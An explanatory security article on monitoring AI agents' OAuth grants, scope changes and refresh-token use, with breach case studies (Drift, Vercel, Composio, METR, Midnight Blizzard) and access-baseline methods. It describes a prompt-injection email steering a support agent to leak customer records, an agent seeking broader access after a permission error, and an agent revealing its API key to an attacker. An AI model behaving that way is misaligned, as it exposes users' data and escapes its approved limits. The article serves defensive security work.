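# Monitoring AI agents' permissions, OAuth grants and refresh tokens for signs of credential abuse

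## How AI agents get access and how that access is abused

OAuth 2.0 is an open standard that lets a program use part of a person's or company's data without holding anyone's password. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out in other systems. They commonly use OAuth to reach email, files, code and customer records. To get access, an agent stores tokens, which are strings of characters, and sends them with its requests. Anyone who copies the right token can usually make the same requests. Monitoring an agent's credentials means recording what access it should have and watching the logs for departures from it.

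*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which predates AI agents, explains the standard with the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the printing service would have to store her password for the site, typically in clear text. It could then open everything in her account, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service that used it.

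In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), South (2025) treats an AI agent that calls outside services as a client application, subject to the same rules as any other. But South also points out that a conventional program acts on a button press or a completed form, while an agent may get a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice and have to infer from it what the user wants and how much authority comes with the request.

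### From consent to the first refresh

Suppose a company's support team sets up an agent that reads the support mailbox and updates customer records.

1. The support manager is the user. (Hardt's term is "resource owner", because she can give access to the mailbox.) The agent is the client application. It sends her browser to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, which here is also the system where staff log in. She enters her password, passes a second-factor check and sees a list of what the agent wants to do. Each item is a scope, a named permission such as permission to read mail. Her approval is consent, and the authorization server stores it as a grant: a record that this application may hold these scopes.
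2. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, which is short-lived and works once. The agent returns the code to the authorization server along with its own client credentials, for instance a secret or a certificate, and receives an access token and a refresh token.
3. The agent makes its first request. It sends the access token to the mail service, which is a resource server, a system that holds the data. The mail service checks that the token hasn't expired and that its scopes cover the request, then returns the new messages. The customer database is another resource server. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, advise restricting each access token to one resource server where feasible, so a careful setup gives the agent one access token for mail and a different one for customer records.
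4. The access token expires. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard that shares its main title with Hardt's, print a sample token with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The agent sends its refresh token to the authorization server, never to the mail service, and gets a fresh access token. The support manager sees none of this and may have gone home.

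The word "grant" has two meanings. Hardt's "authorization grant" is whatever the client exchanges for a token, such as the code in step 2. Administrators usually use "grant" to mean the stored approval, since that is what they can list and revoke.

The refresh in step 4 can't widen the agent's access. Hardt forbids a client from requesting any scope outside the original grant when it refreshes, and a replacement refresh token must have exactly the same scopes as the old one. So if the support agent has more permissions today than it had yesterday, someone or something changed them by another route, and that change is an event to look for.

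Refresh tokens let access tokens be short-lived, which limits the damage if an access token leaks. Agents rely on refresh tokens heavily because, as South observes, a long-running task may outlast the first access token. In Microsoft's system, this continuing access has its own scope, offline_access, which appears on the consent page as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Microsoft implicitly adds this scope to any delegated permission.

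### Acting for a user and acting alone

A delegated permission lets an agent act on behalf of a particular user. The support agent uses one if it reads mail for the support manager. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* describes these permissions as meant for applications with a signed-in user present, and either the user or an administrator can consent to them. The scopes are short text strings, and a few extra letters in a log entry can mean a large change in what an agent may do. For example, Calendars.Read lets an application read a user's calendar, while Calendars.ReadWrite also lets it change the calendar. Mail.Send lets it send mail as the user.

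An application permission lets an agent act in its own name, with no user involved. If the support agent runs every night to merge duplicate customer records, it probably uses this kind of permission. In Microsoft's system, only administrators can consent to application permissions.

An agent needs an account to authenticate under. A non-human account that software uses for this is called a service identity, and an agent identity is one kind. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises, which found 144 for every human identity. It also reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed secrets that programs use in place of a login). These figures are second-hand, and the decimals probably mean little. With shared keys, a log entry identifies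 the key but not which of the agents using it acted.

### Microsoft's agent identities and blueprints

Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, has a dedicated account type for agents, called an agent identity. Microsoft says each one has an identifier, a display name and, optionally, a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. It has no credentials of its own, such as a password, passkey or authenticator app. The credentials belong to its blueprint, the template from which an organization creates agents of one type. A company with separate support agents for Europe and Asia could create two agent identities under one blueprint, and it would use the blueprint's certificate or secret to obtain tokens for both.

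Agent identities can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. Microsoft's blueprints can list certain resources as inheritable. When an administrator grants the blueprint permissions for those resources, every agent identity made from it in that organization receives them automatically, so one approval can expand the access of dozens of agents. Disabling the blueprint stops all the agent identities made from it from authenticating.

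Under this arrangement, users can't approve an agent identity's permissions on a consent screen. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* states that trying to do so returns the error AADSTS82014, and that an administrator must approve the permissions on the blueprint beforehand. EntraDiff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an entry in a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, dates the explicit statement of this rule to 11 August 2026. Confusingly, Microsoft's general description of agent identities still mentions user consent.

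With the approval in place, the agent gets its access to the mailbox as follows.

1. The support manager logs in to a client application, perhaps the support team's web page. The application receives a token with her as the user and the blueprint as the intended recipient.
2. The application passes her token to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra ID, names the agent identity it wants to act as, and receives an exchange token.
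4. The agent identity sends Entra ID both tokens, hers and the exchange token, and asks for a scope on the mail service.
5. Entra ID checks that her token names this blueprint as its audience and that the exchange token belongs to this blueprint and this agent identity. It then issues the access token for the mail service, which Microsoft designs to preserve the user's identity while naming the blueprint as the party acting.

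To refresh, the agent identity sends its refresh token together with an exchange token, so the blueprint's credential comes into play again.

An agent working under application permissions doesn't need a user's token. In Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*, the agent gets its access token with the exchange token alone. The blueprint's credential is therefore the most valuable part of the setup, because anyone who copies it can request tokens for any agent identity under that blueprint that holds application permissions, without a user or a refresh token. Microsoft also supports agents with their own user accounts, for example because they need a mailbox, and that process also starts from the blueprint.

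### Why a copied token works

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A request carries one extra line containing the word "Bearer" and the token. The mail service checks the token's validity and scopes, but not who is sending it. Hardt states that the core standard gives a resource server no way to confirm that the client presenting an access token is the client that received it.

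The thief is also never prompted to log in. The support manager supplied her password and second factor at the start, and the token was issued as a result, so switching to a stronger second factor would not affect a token that already exists. Microsoft logs a refresh as a "non-interactive" sign-in, one in which the user supplies no authentication factor. Long activity with no login might look odd on a human account, but an agent identity in Entra ID never logs in interactively, so its legitimate traffic looks the same as the thief's.

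The IP address may not reveal a stolen token either. For confidential clients (those that can keep a secret), Microsoft's log of non-interactive user sign-ins shows the address used when the token was first issued, not the one that sent the refresh request. All agent identities are confidential clients. If that description is accurate, a thief could refresh a token from another continent and the log entry would still show the original address.

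Stolen refresh tokens are harder to use than stolen access tokens when the client is confidential, as the support agent is. The authorization server binds a refresh token to the client that received it, and a confidential client must authenticate itself at each refresh, so a thief with only the agent's refresh token couldn't use it. A thief who broke into the server where the agent runs might well find the client's secret too, and the two together would be more useful than an access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full scope of the client's access and aren't limited to one resource. Public clients, such as many desktop applications, have no secret to authenticate with, so the authorization server must either tie their refresh tokens to a key or use rotation, which replaces the refresh token at every exchange.

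Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, but a token can instead be tied to a key. With these "sender-constrained" tokens, the client must prove it knows a secret before the server accepts the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this protection for access tokens generally, but warn that an attacker who gets both the token and the key can get around it.

### Three sources of abuse

The most obvious way to abuse an agent's access is to steal a copy of its token, as attackers did in 2025 with tokens from Drift, a sales chat product. The thief's requests come from a different machine, either while the agent is running or after it has stopped, and the agent itself may have worked perfectly.

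An attacker can also steer the agent through what it reads, without stealing its credentials. This is called prompt injection, and a support mailbox is highly exposed to it because anyone can email it. Below an ordinary complaint, a message might contain an instruction to look up other customers' records and include them in the reply. If the agent complies, it uses its own token from its usual machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that injected prompts, stolen credentials and abused tool access all occur without changing the underlying model, so inspecting the model would reveal none of them.

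Finally, an agent can exceed its mandate without an attacker being involved. Asked to clean up duplicate records, the support agent might delete accounts that merely look alike. Or it might meet a permission error, find a way to request broader access, and request it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs. Scopes limit what an agent can access, but its mandate is usually narrower and exists only in someone's instructions. South sees this gap as partly inherent, because approving a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with giving it the least access it needs.

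The remedy depends on the cause. Revoking a stolen refresh token stops a thief who has no other access, once the access tokens already obtained with it expire or are revoked. An agent steered by an email will return to the same mailbox with its new tokens and may obey that email again. An agent that overreached on its own needs narrower permissions or different instructions, because replacing its tokens doesn't change what it can do or what it was told to do.

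### Three signals

An authorization server can record consent and token exchanges, but not each request that an agent makes to the mail service with an access token it already has. Three signals come from the authorization server, and all of them have this limit.

- *Scope expansion* is an increase in what an existing agent identity may do, whether through a wider grant of its own or through its blueprint. It can reveal that an attacker, a careless administrator or the agent itself has obtained access beyond what the organization approved.
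- A *new grant* is a stored approval that did not exist before, for an application or agent that may itself be new. It can reveal that someone has opened a separate route to the data, one that might keep working after the organization revokes the first.
- *Refresh-token velocity* is the number of refresh-token exchanges per unit of time, counted for one token, one agent or one application. It can reveal a second party refreshing from a copy, or an agent working at a pace or at hours that its task doesn't explain.

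## What past break-ins left in the credential logs

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy customer records from other companies. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attacker's actions in its Salesforce account, much of it timed to the second. The timeline contains logins, queries and a bulk export, but no new grant or change in scope, so those two signals probably never appeared at Cloudflare. Cloudflare gives no refresh-token counts, so we can't tell whether the third signal did.

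If a victim's report doesn't mention a new grant, the company may have checked and found none, or it may never have looked. "None reported" therefore doesn't establish that there were none, which matters for most of the cases below.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and unchanged grants

Companies put Drift on their websites so that visitors could chat with it. Many also gave it a grant to connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Salesloft held all of these companies' tokens. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to a vendor guide that CyberScoop cites.

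The attacker reached the tokens through Salesloft's own systems. Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, and published Mandiant's findings in the Salesloft *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs). They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Neither Mandiant's summary nor Salesloft's updates explains how the attacker first got into the GitHub account, an omission CyberScoop pointed out at the time.

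The guest user is the closest thing to a new grant in this case. The attacker added it at least five weeks before the first known theft of customer data, so an alert could have come early. But the alert would have gone to Salesloft, not to its customers, who could not see Salesloft's GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's own report on the campaign, date the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. At Cloudflare the sequence ran as follows, in UTC:

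- **9 August, 11:51.** The attacker tests an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, using TruffleHog, a tool that searches for secrets. The test fails. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that it may have come from another Drift victim.
- **12 August, 22:14.** The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift integration's credential, from an AWS address. One second later they request a list of every type of record in it.
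- **13 August, 19:33.** They log in again, look up how Salesforce structures support cases, and run a broad query on them.
- **14 August, 00:17 to 11:09.** They count accounts, contacts and users, study how the support team handles cases, and look up the limits on API use.
- **16 August, 19:26.** They log in and count the support cases.
- **17 August, 11:11.** They log in from a new address, at the hosting company DigitalOcean, and start a bulk export. It takes just over three minutes. At 11:15:42 they delete the export job.
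- **20 August.** Salesloft revokes the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all its customers.
- **23 August.** Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare, which begins its response.

Cloudflare logged the attacker's logins, queries and export. It inferred the attacker's reasons, for example that they looked up the API limits to stay under them and avoid detection.

The attacker deleted the export job, removing what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence, but Cloudflare's staff could reconstruct the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker had deleted query jobs elsewhere too, but that the logs were intact. Someone who checked only the list of jobs in Salesforce would have missed the theft, which could still be found in the event logs.

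The attacker wanted credentials more than customer lists. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data platform. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste keys into them when asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. But any key that a victim overlooked could have given the attacker access to a system that Drift was never connected to, and a review of Drift's grants would not have revealed it.

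The usual figure for the size of the campaign comes from Larsen, who told Cybersecurity Dive that Google was "aware of over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That isn't a count of confirmed thefts. Cloudflare says hundreds of organizations were affected.

#### Which signals would have appeared

The attacker didn't need a new grant because Cloudflare had already allowed Drift to read support cases, and the stolen credential carried that permission. A wider scope would have helped only if the attacker had wanted something that Drift couldn't access.

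Harmless new grants appeared later because Salesloft, after revoking the connections, asked Drift administrators to disconnect the integration, reconnect it, log in and authorize it. An alert on new grants would not have fired during the theft, but would have fired when an administrator reauthorized the integration.

Refresh-token velocity is harder to judge. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access tokens and refresh tokens, but the published accounts don't establish which type the attacker used at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's timeline lists four logins on four different days. If each was a refresh-token exchange (Cloudflare doesn't say so), the attacker added at most one exchange a day. An integration that refreshes every hour makes 24 exchanges a day, and a 25th would hardly stand out. Salesforce runs the service for all the victims, so it might have noticed one address using many companies'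 tokens. That depends on how the attacker worked at the other victims and on whether Salesforce compares token use across customers.

The most useful clue at Cloudflare was the source IP address. Genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and during the response Salesloft told its integration partners to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. If Cloudflare had already been applying that rule, the login on 12 August would have triggered an alert four and a half days before the export. Eighteen of the 20 malicious addresses Google published were exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and a sales chatbot like Drift has no obvious reason to use it.

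Cloudflare might also have learned something from the revocation. Salesloft cut the connection on 20 August and posted a notice, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that this might concern its own systems. Nobody told Cloudflare it was affected until three days later. An unexplained revocation by a vendor is also a credential event, and it is worth asking the vendor about.

#### The mailboxes

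Salesloft at first said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which suggests that the revocation on 20 August hadn't covered them and that they still worked almost three weeks after the attacker first used them.

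The grants in this case were also old. Elastic, a search software company, had not been notified that it was affected, but it knew it used Drift, so it investigated after the public disclosure on 26 August. It found its Salesforce environment untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email. Elastic found that account without an alert, by checking more than the one integration in the news.

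### Vercel: a grant that looked legitimate

Before the 2026 break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, an employee made a new OAuth grant that the company could have reviewed.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company released an office suite in June 2025 that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired investigators, told the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It concluded only on 19 April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had also "likely" taken users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

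According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include keys and passwords. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in at Context.ai to password-stealing malware in about February 2026, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions this in its notice.

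The employee's approval created a new grant in Vercel's Workspace, where an administrator could presumably have seen it. A real employee had approved a real product, possibly many months before anyone stole the token, so an alert only for malicious applications would have missed it. An alert for broad permissions might have caught it, since "Allow All" is a lot of access for an office suite that Vercel hadn't bought. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant that access.

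Neither company reports a wider scope or a second grant when the attacker used the token, and "Allow All" left few permissions to add. Neither gives the date of that use or any refresh counts. Context.ai had closed its AWS environment in March, but closing token storage doesn't revoke the tokens at Google, so they might have kept working for as long as the grants remained in place.

Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that other organizations could search for it. Such a search needs only a list of existing grants and can find exposure in minutes, but someone else has to discover the problem first. Vercel also searched its own logs of network requests and environment variable reads for other affected customers. It found a few more accounts affected by the same incident, and some with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated.

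### Composio: thousands of connections in one place

Composio links AI agents to outside services such as GitHub and Gmail and stores the credentials for those links. On 21 May 2026, an attacker got in through an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failed connections. According to Composio (2026), the attacker abused that tool to gain greater access to the systems that repair connections automatically, and eventually ran their own code.

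Composio lists 5,001 GitHub connections as leaked, along with 12 for Gmail and a few for other services. Together these were about 0.3% of its active connections. It also revoked 5,241 of its own API keys because they were in a cache that the attacker "likely had access to", but it didn't claim to know that anyone had copied them.

Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. The first entry in its public update log is from 11:45 that morning, too late for customers to have stopped anything in that window. Hyperagent, an agent platform built partly on Composio, learned late that night that the breach affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens, according to its *Composio Security Incident*. Those customers had connected GitHub to Hyperagent, and some may never have heard of Composio.

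Composio reports no new grants and no wider scopes at GitHub or the other services. As in the Drift case, the stolen credentials already had the permissions that made them worth stealing. The attacker may have expanded their permissions inside Composio when they gained access to the repair systems. If that involved a logged permission change, only Composio could have seen it. The attacker may instead have made the tool misuse permissions it already had, which would not have logged a permission change.

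Composio doesn't publish refresh counts either. Someone who copies access tokens and uses them within the hour doesn't need to refresh them. As a precaution, Composio later stopped one of its APIs from showing access tokens to callers, which hints that it had this kind of copying in mind.

Composio says the attacker used some stolen Gmail tokens to read mail and also to log in to some of its auxiliary systems as employees. These systems let people log in with a "magic link", a one-time link sent by email. With an employee's Gmail token, the attacker could request a link and open it from the mailbox. Permission to read mail therefore in effect gave access to any system that accepted login links sent to that mailbox, without any change to the Gmail grant. The system the attacker entered would probably have recorded a normal login.

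Customers who watched for new credentials also faced a false alarm, because an entry named "composio-service-key" kept appearing for some of them. Composio explained that this was a known bug and that they could safely delete the entry. After Composio revoked the connections it could, customers had to reauthorize their applications, which would have produced another wave of legitimate new grants.

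### METR: a key with no grant behind it

An attacker stole an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, without using an OAuth grant (METR, 2026). In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents from a dashboard on a personal cloud server. The dashboard should have required a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-written code silently disabled the check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its model-provider API key, which the agent revealed. The attacker also added an SSH key so they could log back in to the server remotely.

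Over three weeks, the attacker used the API key to consume about $600,000 in model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

A key like this works without user consent or token refresh, so all three signals are missing by design. The SSH key was a new credential, but it was on a researcher's personal server, which METR's monitoring may not have covered. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines.

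The remaining sign was the amount of usage, and METR's reasons for missing it also apply to refresh counts. Its staff run large evaluations, so they were used to heavy usage and spurious rate-limit errors. Their internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time it couldn't set a limit on that kind of key. The increase was large, and METR eventually recognized that no evaluation accounted for it. But a count is of little use to people who don't know what is normal, and that is hard to define for agents that work in irregular bursts.

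In a second incident at METR, in May 2026, attackers probed its public systems and, among other things, attempted OAuth token grants. METR doesn't report that any of these attempts succeeded. It learned of the campaign from a tip-off.

### Hugging Face: agents using stolen credentials

AI agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cites OpenAI's account of a model that combined several methods of attack, including stolen credentials. The stolen credentials could have been passwords, API keys or OAuth tokens. We can't tell from that phrase whether any grant, scope or refresh count changed, or whether the agents created their own credentials, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against any of the three signals.

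### Midnight Blizzard: an attacker who created grants

An older case that didn't involve an AI agent shows where the grant and scope signals work well. Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's corporate systems in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the break-in on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024).

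The group got in by trying a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, until one worked on an old test account without a second login factor. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) gives the steps that came next:

1. The group took over an old test OAuth application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
2. It created more OAuth applications of its own.
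3. It created a new user account and used it to consent to those applications.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role named full_access_as_app, which opens mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
5. It logged in to Exchange Online through the new applications and went after employees' email.

Steps 2 to 4 would have produced several credential events in Microsoft's own directory: new applications, a new user, consent, and a powerful new role. The consent was a new grant, and giving the role to applications that already existed was scope expansion. Both came before the group used those applications to reach mailboxes, which required the role. Microsoft doesn't give dates for any of these steps.

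Microsoft doesn't credit these events with the discovery, either. It says it found the attack by reviewing activity in Exchange Web Services, an interface through which programs read mailboxes, together with audit logs and its knowledge of the group. The audit logs may have included the grants, but Microsoft doesn't make that clear. One of the detection rules it recommended afterwards flags any application that receives full_access_as_app, which matches step 4 almost exactly. Another flags a user who gives a previously unknown application offline access.

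Refresh counts would probably have been useless, because the role is an application permission and needs no refresh token.

IP addresses were also much less useful than in the Drift case. Midnight Blizzard sent its traffic through residential proxies, which are ordinary home internet connections, and changed addresses so often that Microsoft called detection based on known bad addresses infeasible. Salesloft's rule might have worked better, because it lists the good addresses and treats all others as suspect. A company can write that rule more easily for an agent that runs on known servers than for employees who work from home and travel.

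### How much warning each signal could have given

The table covers the period before each victim discovered the break-in. "None reported" refers to the published accounts.

| Case | Scope expansion | New grant | Refresh-token velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | None reported | None reported at customers; a guest user added to Salesloft's GitHub account | Unknown |
| Vercel, 2026 | None reported | Yes, the employee's "Allow All" approval, in Vercel's Workspace | Unknown |
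| Composio, 2026 | None reported at connected services; unknown inside Composio | None reported | Unknown |
| METR key theft, 2026 | Not applicable | Not applicable; the attacker added an SSH key | Not applicable |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 | Yes, in Microsoft's directory | Yes, in Microsoft's directory | Unknown; probably nothing to count for the mailbox access |

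*New grants* could have given the longest warning. At Vercel, it might have been up to about nine months, from the release of Context.ai's product in June 2025 to the March 2026 break-in. That warning would have been about a risky permission, since no attack had begun. At Microsoft, it was at most six or seven weeks, and less if the group waited before creating the applications. Drift's customers would have had no warning.

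*Scope expansion* appears clearly only in the Midnight Blizzard case. An immediate alert on the new role might have come before the group read any mail through the new applications, but without dates we can't tell how long before.

*Refresh-token velocity* has no measured warning time in any of these cases. At best, it would have given Cloudflare four and a half days' warning, the same as an address check. That would have required the attacker's first login to be a token refresh, and something to distinguish that one exchange from Drift's own.

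## Recording what each agent is allowed to hold

An access baseline lists the identities, grants, scopes and credentials that the organization has approved for an agent. It is needed because a grant alone doesn't show whether the agent's scope has expanded beyond what was approved. Suppose the support agent's grant includes Files.Read.All today. This is scope expansion if the company approved the agent only for mail and customer records, but not if someone approved and recorded file access last month.

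A simpler method is to compare today's grants with yesterday's. This finds changes but misses any unnecessary access that already existed on the first day. It would not have flagged the old test application that Midnight Blizzard took over, because the application's elevated access hadn't changed. A baseline might have flagged it, since somebody would have had to write down why a test application needed that access.

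### A baseline for the support agent

This example is invented, and so are the scope names for the customer database. The mail scopes are Microsoft's.

| Field | Entry on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owner | Support engineering lead; the support manager is the sponsor |
| Purpose | Read support mail, send replies, update customer records, erase a customer's data on request (about four times a year) |
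| Identities | One agent identity, its blueprint, and the support manager, on whose behalf it acts |
| Approved scopes | Mail.Read, Mail.Send, offline_access, records.update, records.erase |
| Reachable resources | The support mailbox; records of European customers |
| Credential types | The blueprint's certificate, access tokens, refresh tokens; no API keys |
| Expected networks | Two addresses at the company's cloud host |
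| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |
| Approver | Head of identity management, with the number of the change request |

The record should include the blueprint because the agent identity can inherit permissions from it. The list of networks has to exist before an attack, as the Drift case showed. Recording "No API keys" is useful because a key like the one stolen from METR has no grant or refresh token to monitor, so the key's existence may be the only departure from the record that anyone can notice.

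The approver should also record why the agent has these scopes and not others, because there isn't always a single smallest set to choose. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permission allows which operation. For about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's tables, two or more different sets of permissions would each be enough, without including any the task didn't need. For example, an agent that manages application registrations could hold Application.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 243 operations, 153 of which change something, or two other permissions that together reach 297 operations, only 20 of which change anything. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about what the agent can read or what it can change. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the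 grant. The 30% figure is for tasks generated from the tables, and it might be quite different for the tasks companies actually give to agents.

### Comparing it with a later snapshot

Four months later the owner exports what the agent actually holds, including what it inherits.

| Permission | In the baseline? | In the snapshot of 1 October? | Used in the last 90 days? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
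| Mail.Read, Mail.Send, offline_access, records.update | Yes | Yes | Yes | As approved |
| Calendars.Read | Yes, added 14 August | Yes | Yes | Approved addition |
| Files.Read.All | No | Yes | No | Unexplained addition |
| records.erase | Yes | Yes | No | Unused permission |

In August the support team wanted the agent to check the manager's calendar before offering customers a call. The owner requested Calendars.Read, and the approver agreed and updated the baseline the same day. Without that update, the comparison would have raised a false alarm.

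Nobody recorded a reason for Files.Read.All. An attacker may have added it, or an administrator may have added it to the blueprint for the Asian support agent without realizing that the European one would inherit it. The owner has to find out who made the change and where. If the owner adds the scope to the baseline merely because the agent already has it, the discrepancy will clear but the access will remain.

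The erase permission matches the baseline, so comparing the agent's current permissions with the baseline would never flag it. Flagging it requires a record of which permissions the agent uses.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

Anton Staykov, in *Your Agent Is Becoming the Crown Jewel*, calls the difference between the two the "grant-versus-use gap". He describes unused scopes as dead weight at best, and at worst as capability that is already in position for an attacker. To find the gap, the owner could:

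1. List every scope the agent holds, inherited ones included.
2. Collect the requests it made to mail, files and customer records over some period, from the logs of those services.
3. Look up which scopes permit each request.
4. Find the smallest set of scopes that covers all the requests. The rest are candidates for removal.

Step 4 involves removing redundant scopes as well as those that never match a request. Xu found that 46% of Google's API methods with listed scopes accept more than one. If an agent holds both a read-only scope and a read-write scope for the same mailbox but only ever reads, every request matches both. Both then appear to be in use, even though the read-write scope can be removed.

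An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that the agent needs it, either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed. Requests made with stolen credentials also count as use. At Cloudflare, the attacker's queries would have made Drift's permission to read support cases look well used.

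An agent that nobody uses is the easiest gap to close. Token Security, a security vendor, says that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never run, though their credentials still worked. Its chief executive discusses the figure in a Help Net Security interview, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. The interview doesn't describe the sample or give the chatbots' ages, so the figure might include chatbots created the day before. Token Security also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials, which revoking an OAuth grant wouldn't disable.

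#### How long to watch before removing a permission

Staykov wants reviewers to ask whether the agent used a scope in the last N days, but he doesn't suggest a value for N. The right value depends on the agent's least frequent legitimate task. For a scheduled task, the window has to cover a full cycle with some margin, so a permission for the annual audit needs one longer than a year.

Irregular tasks are harder. If erasure requests arrive at random, one every 90 days on average, the chance of seeing none in a window of *w* days is $e^{-w/90}$. That chance is 72% for a 30-day window, 37% for 90 days, 14% for 180 and 5% for 270. A rule that removes any permission unused for 90 days would therefore have a better than one-in-three chance, in any given 90 days, of removing one the agent still needs.

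On the next request, the agent gets a permission error and the customer's data stays where it is. Someone in a hurry may then restore access with a broader scope than the agent originally had.

The owner can avoid some of this by writing rare tasks and their rough frequency into the baseline, as the purpose field above does. A longer window is fine for a harmless permission but undesirable for one as destructive as records.erase. Since there are only about four requests a year, an administrator could grant that permission for each one and revoke it afterwards.

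### What a scope name leaves out

Effective access is the data an agent can reach. For a delegated permission, it is the overlap between the scope and what the user can open. An application permission can cover the whole organization. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) studies third-party Microsoft 365 applications and gives the example of User.Read, which lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, and User.Read.All, which covers every user in the organization.

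The delegated permission Files.Read.All might give an agent access to a few folders of templates when it acts for a new support employee, and to payroll when it acts for the finance director. The grant has the same scope name in both cases because, as *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains, OAuth scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what that user may do. The service that holds the data controls the user's access.

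An agent's access can grow while its grant stays the same, for example when a colleague shares a folder of contracts with the support manager, or when she joins a group that can open board papers. Neither event involves consent or a new scope, so an alert for scope expansion would miss both. To catch them, someone has to periodically compare what the user's account can open with the "reachable resources" field. Some of the data the account can open may also give access to other systems, as the emailed login links did at Composio.

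Vendors' risk ratings are of limited use. Microsoft rates most permissions from 1 to 4. Xu found that Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 operations, and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11, both have the top rating. The second can still do harm because it lets an application create OAuth grants, but an approver couldn't tell from the rating that the first reaches about thirty times as many operations.

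Some permissions can be tied to particular resources. For example, Microsoft's resource-specific consent can limit an application to one team or chat in Teams. For these permissions, the baseline should include the resource as well as the scope.

### When one agent passes work to another

The support agent might hand parts of its job to other agents, perhaps one that translates messages and one that updates records. Ibrahim and Li say that authority must get narrower at each handover, a property called attenuation. The translator needs the text of one message but not access to the mailbox. The records agent needs permission to update one customer's record but not to send mail.

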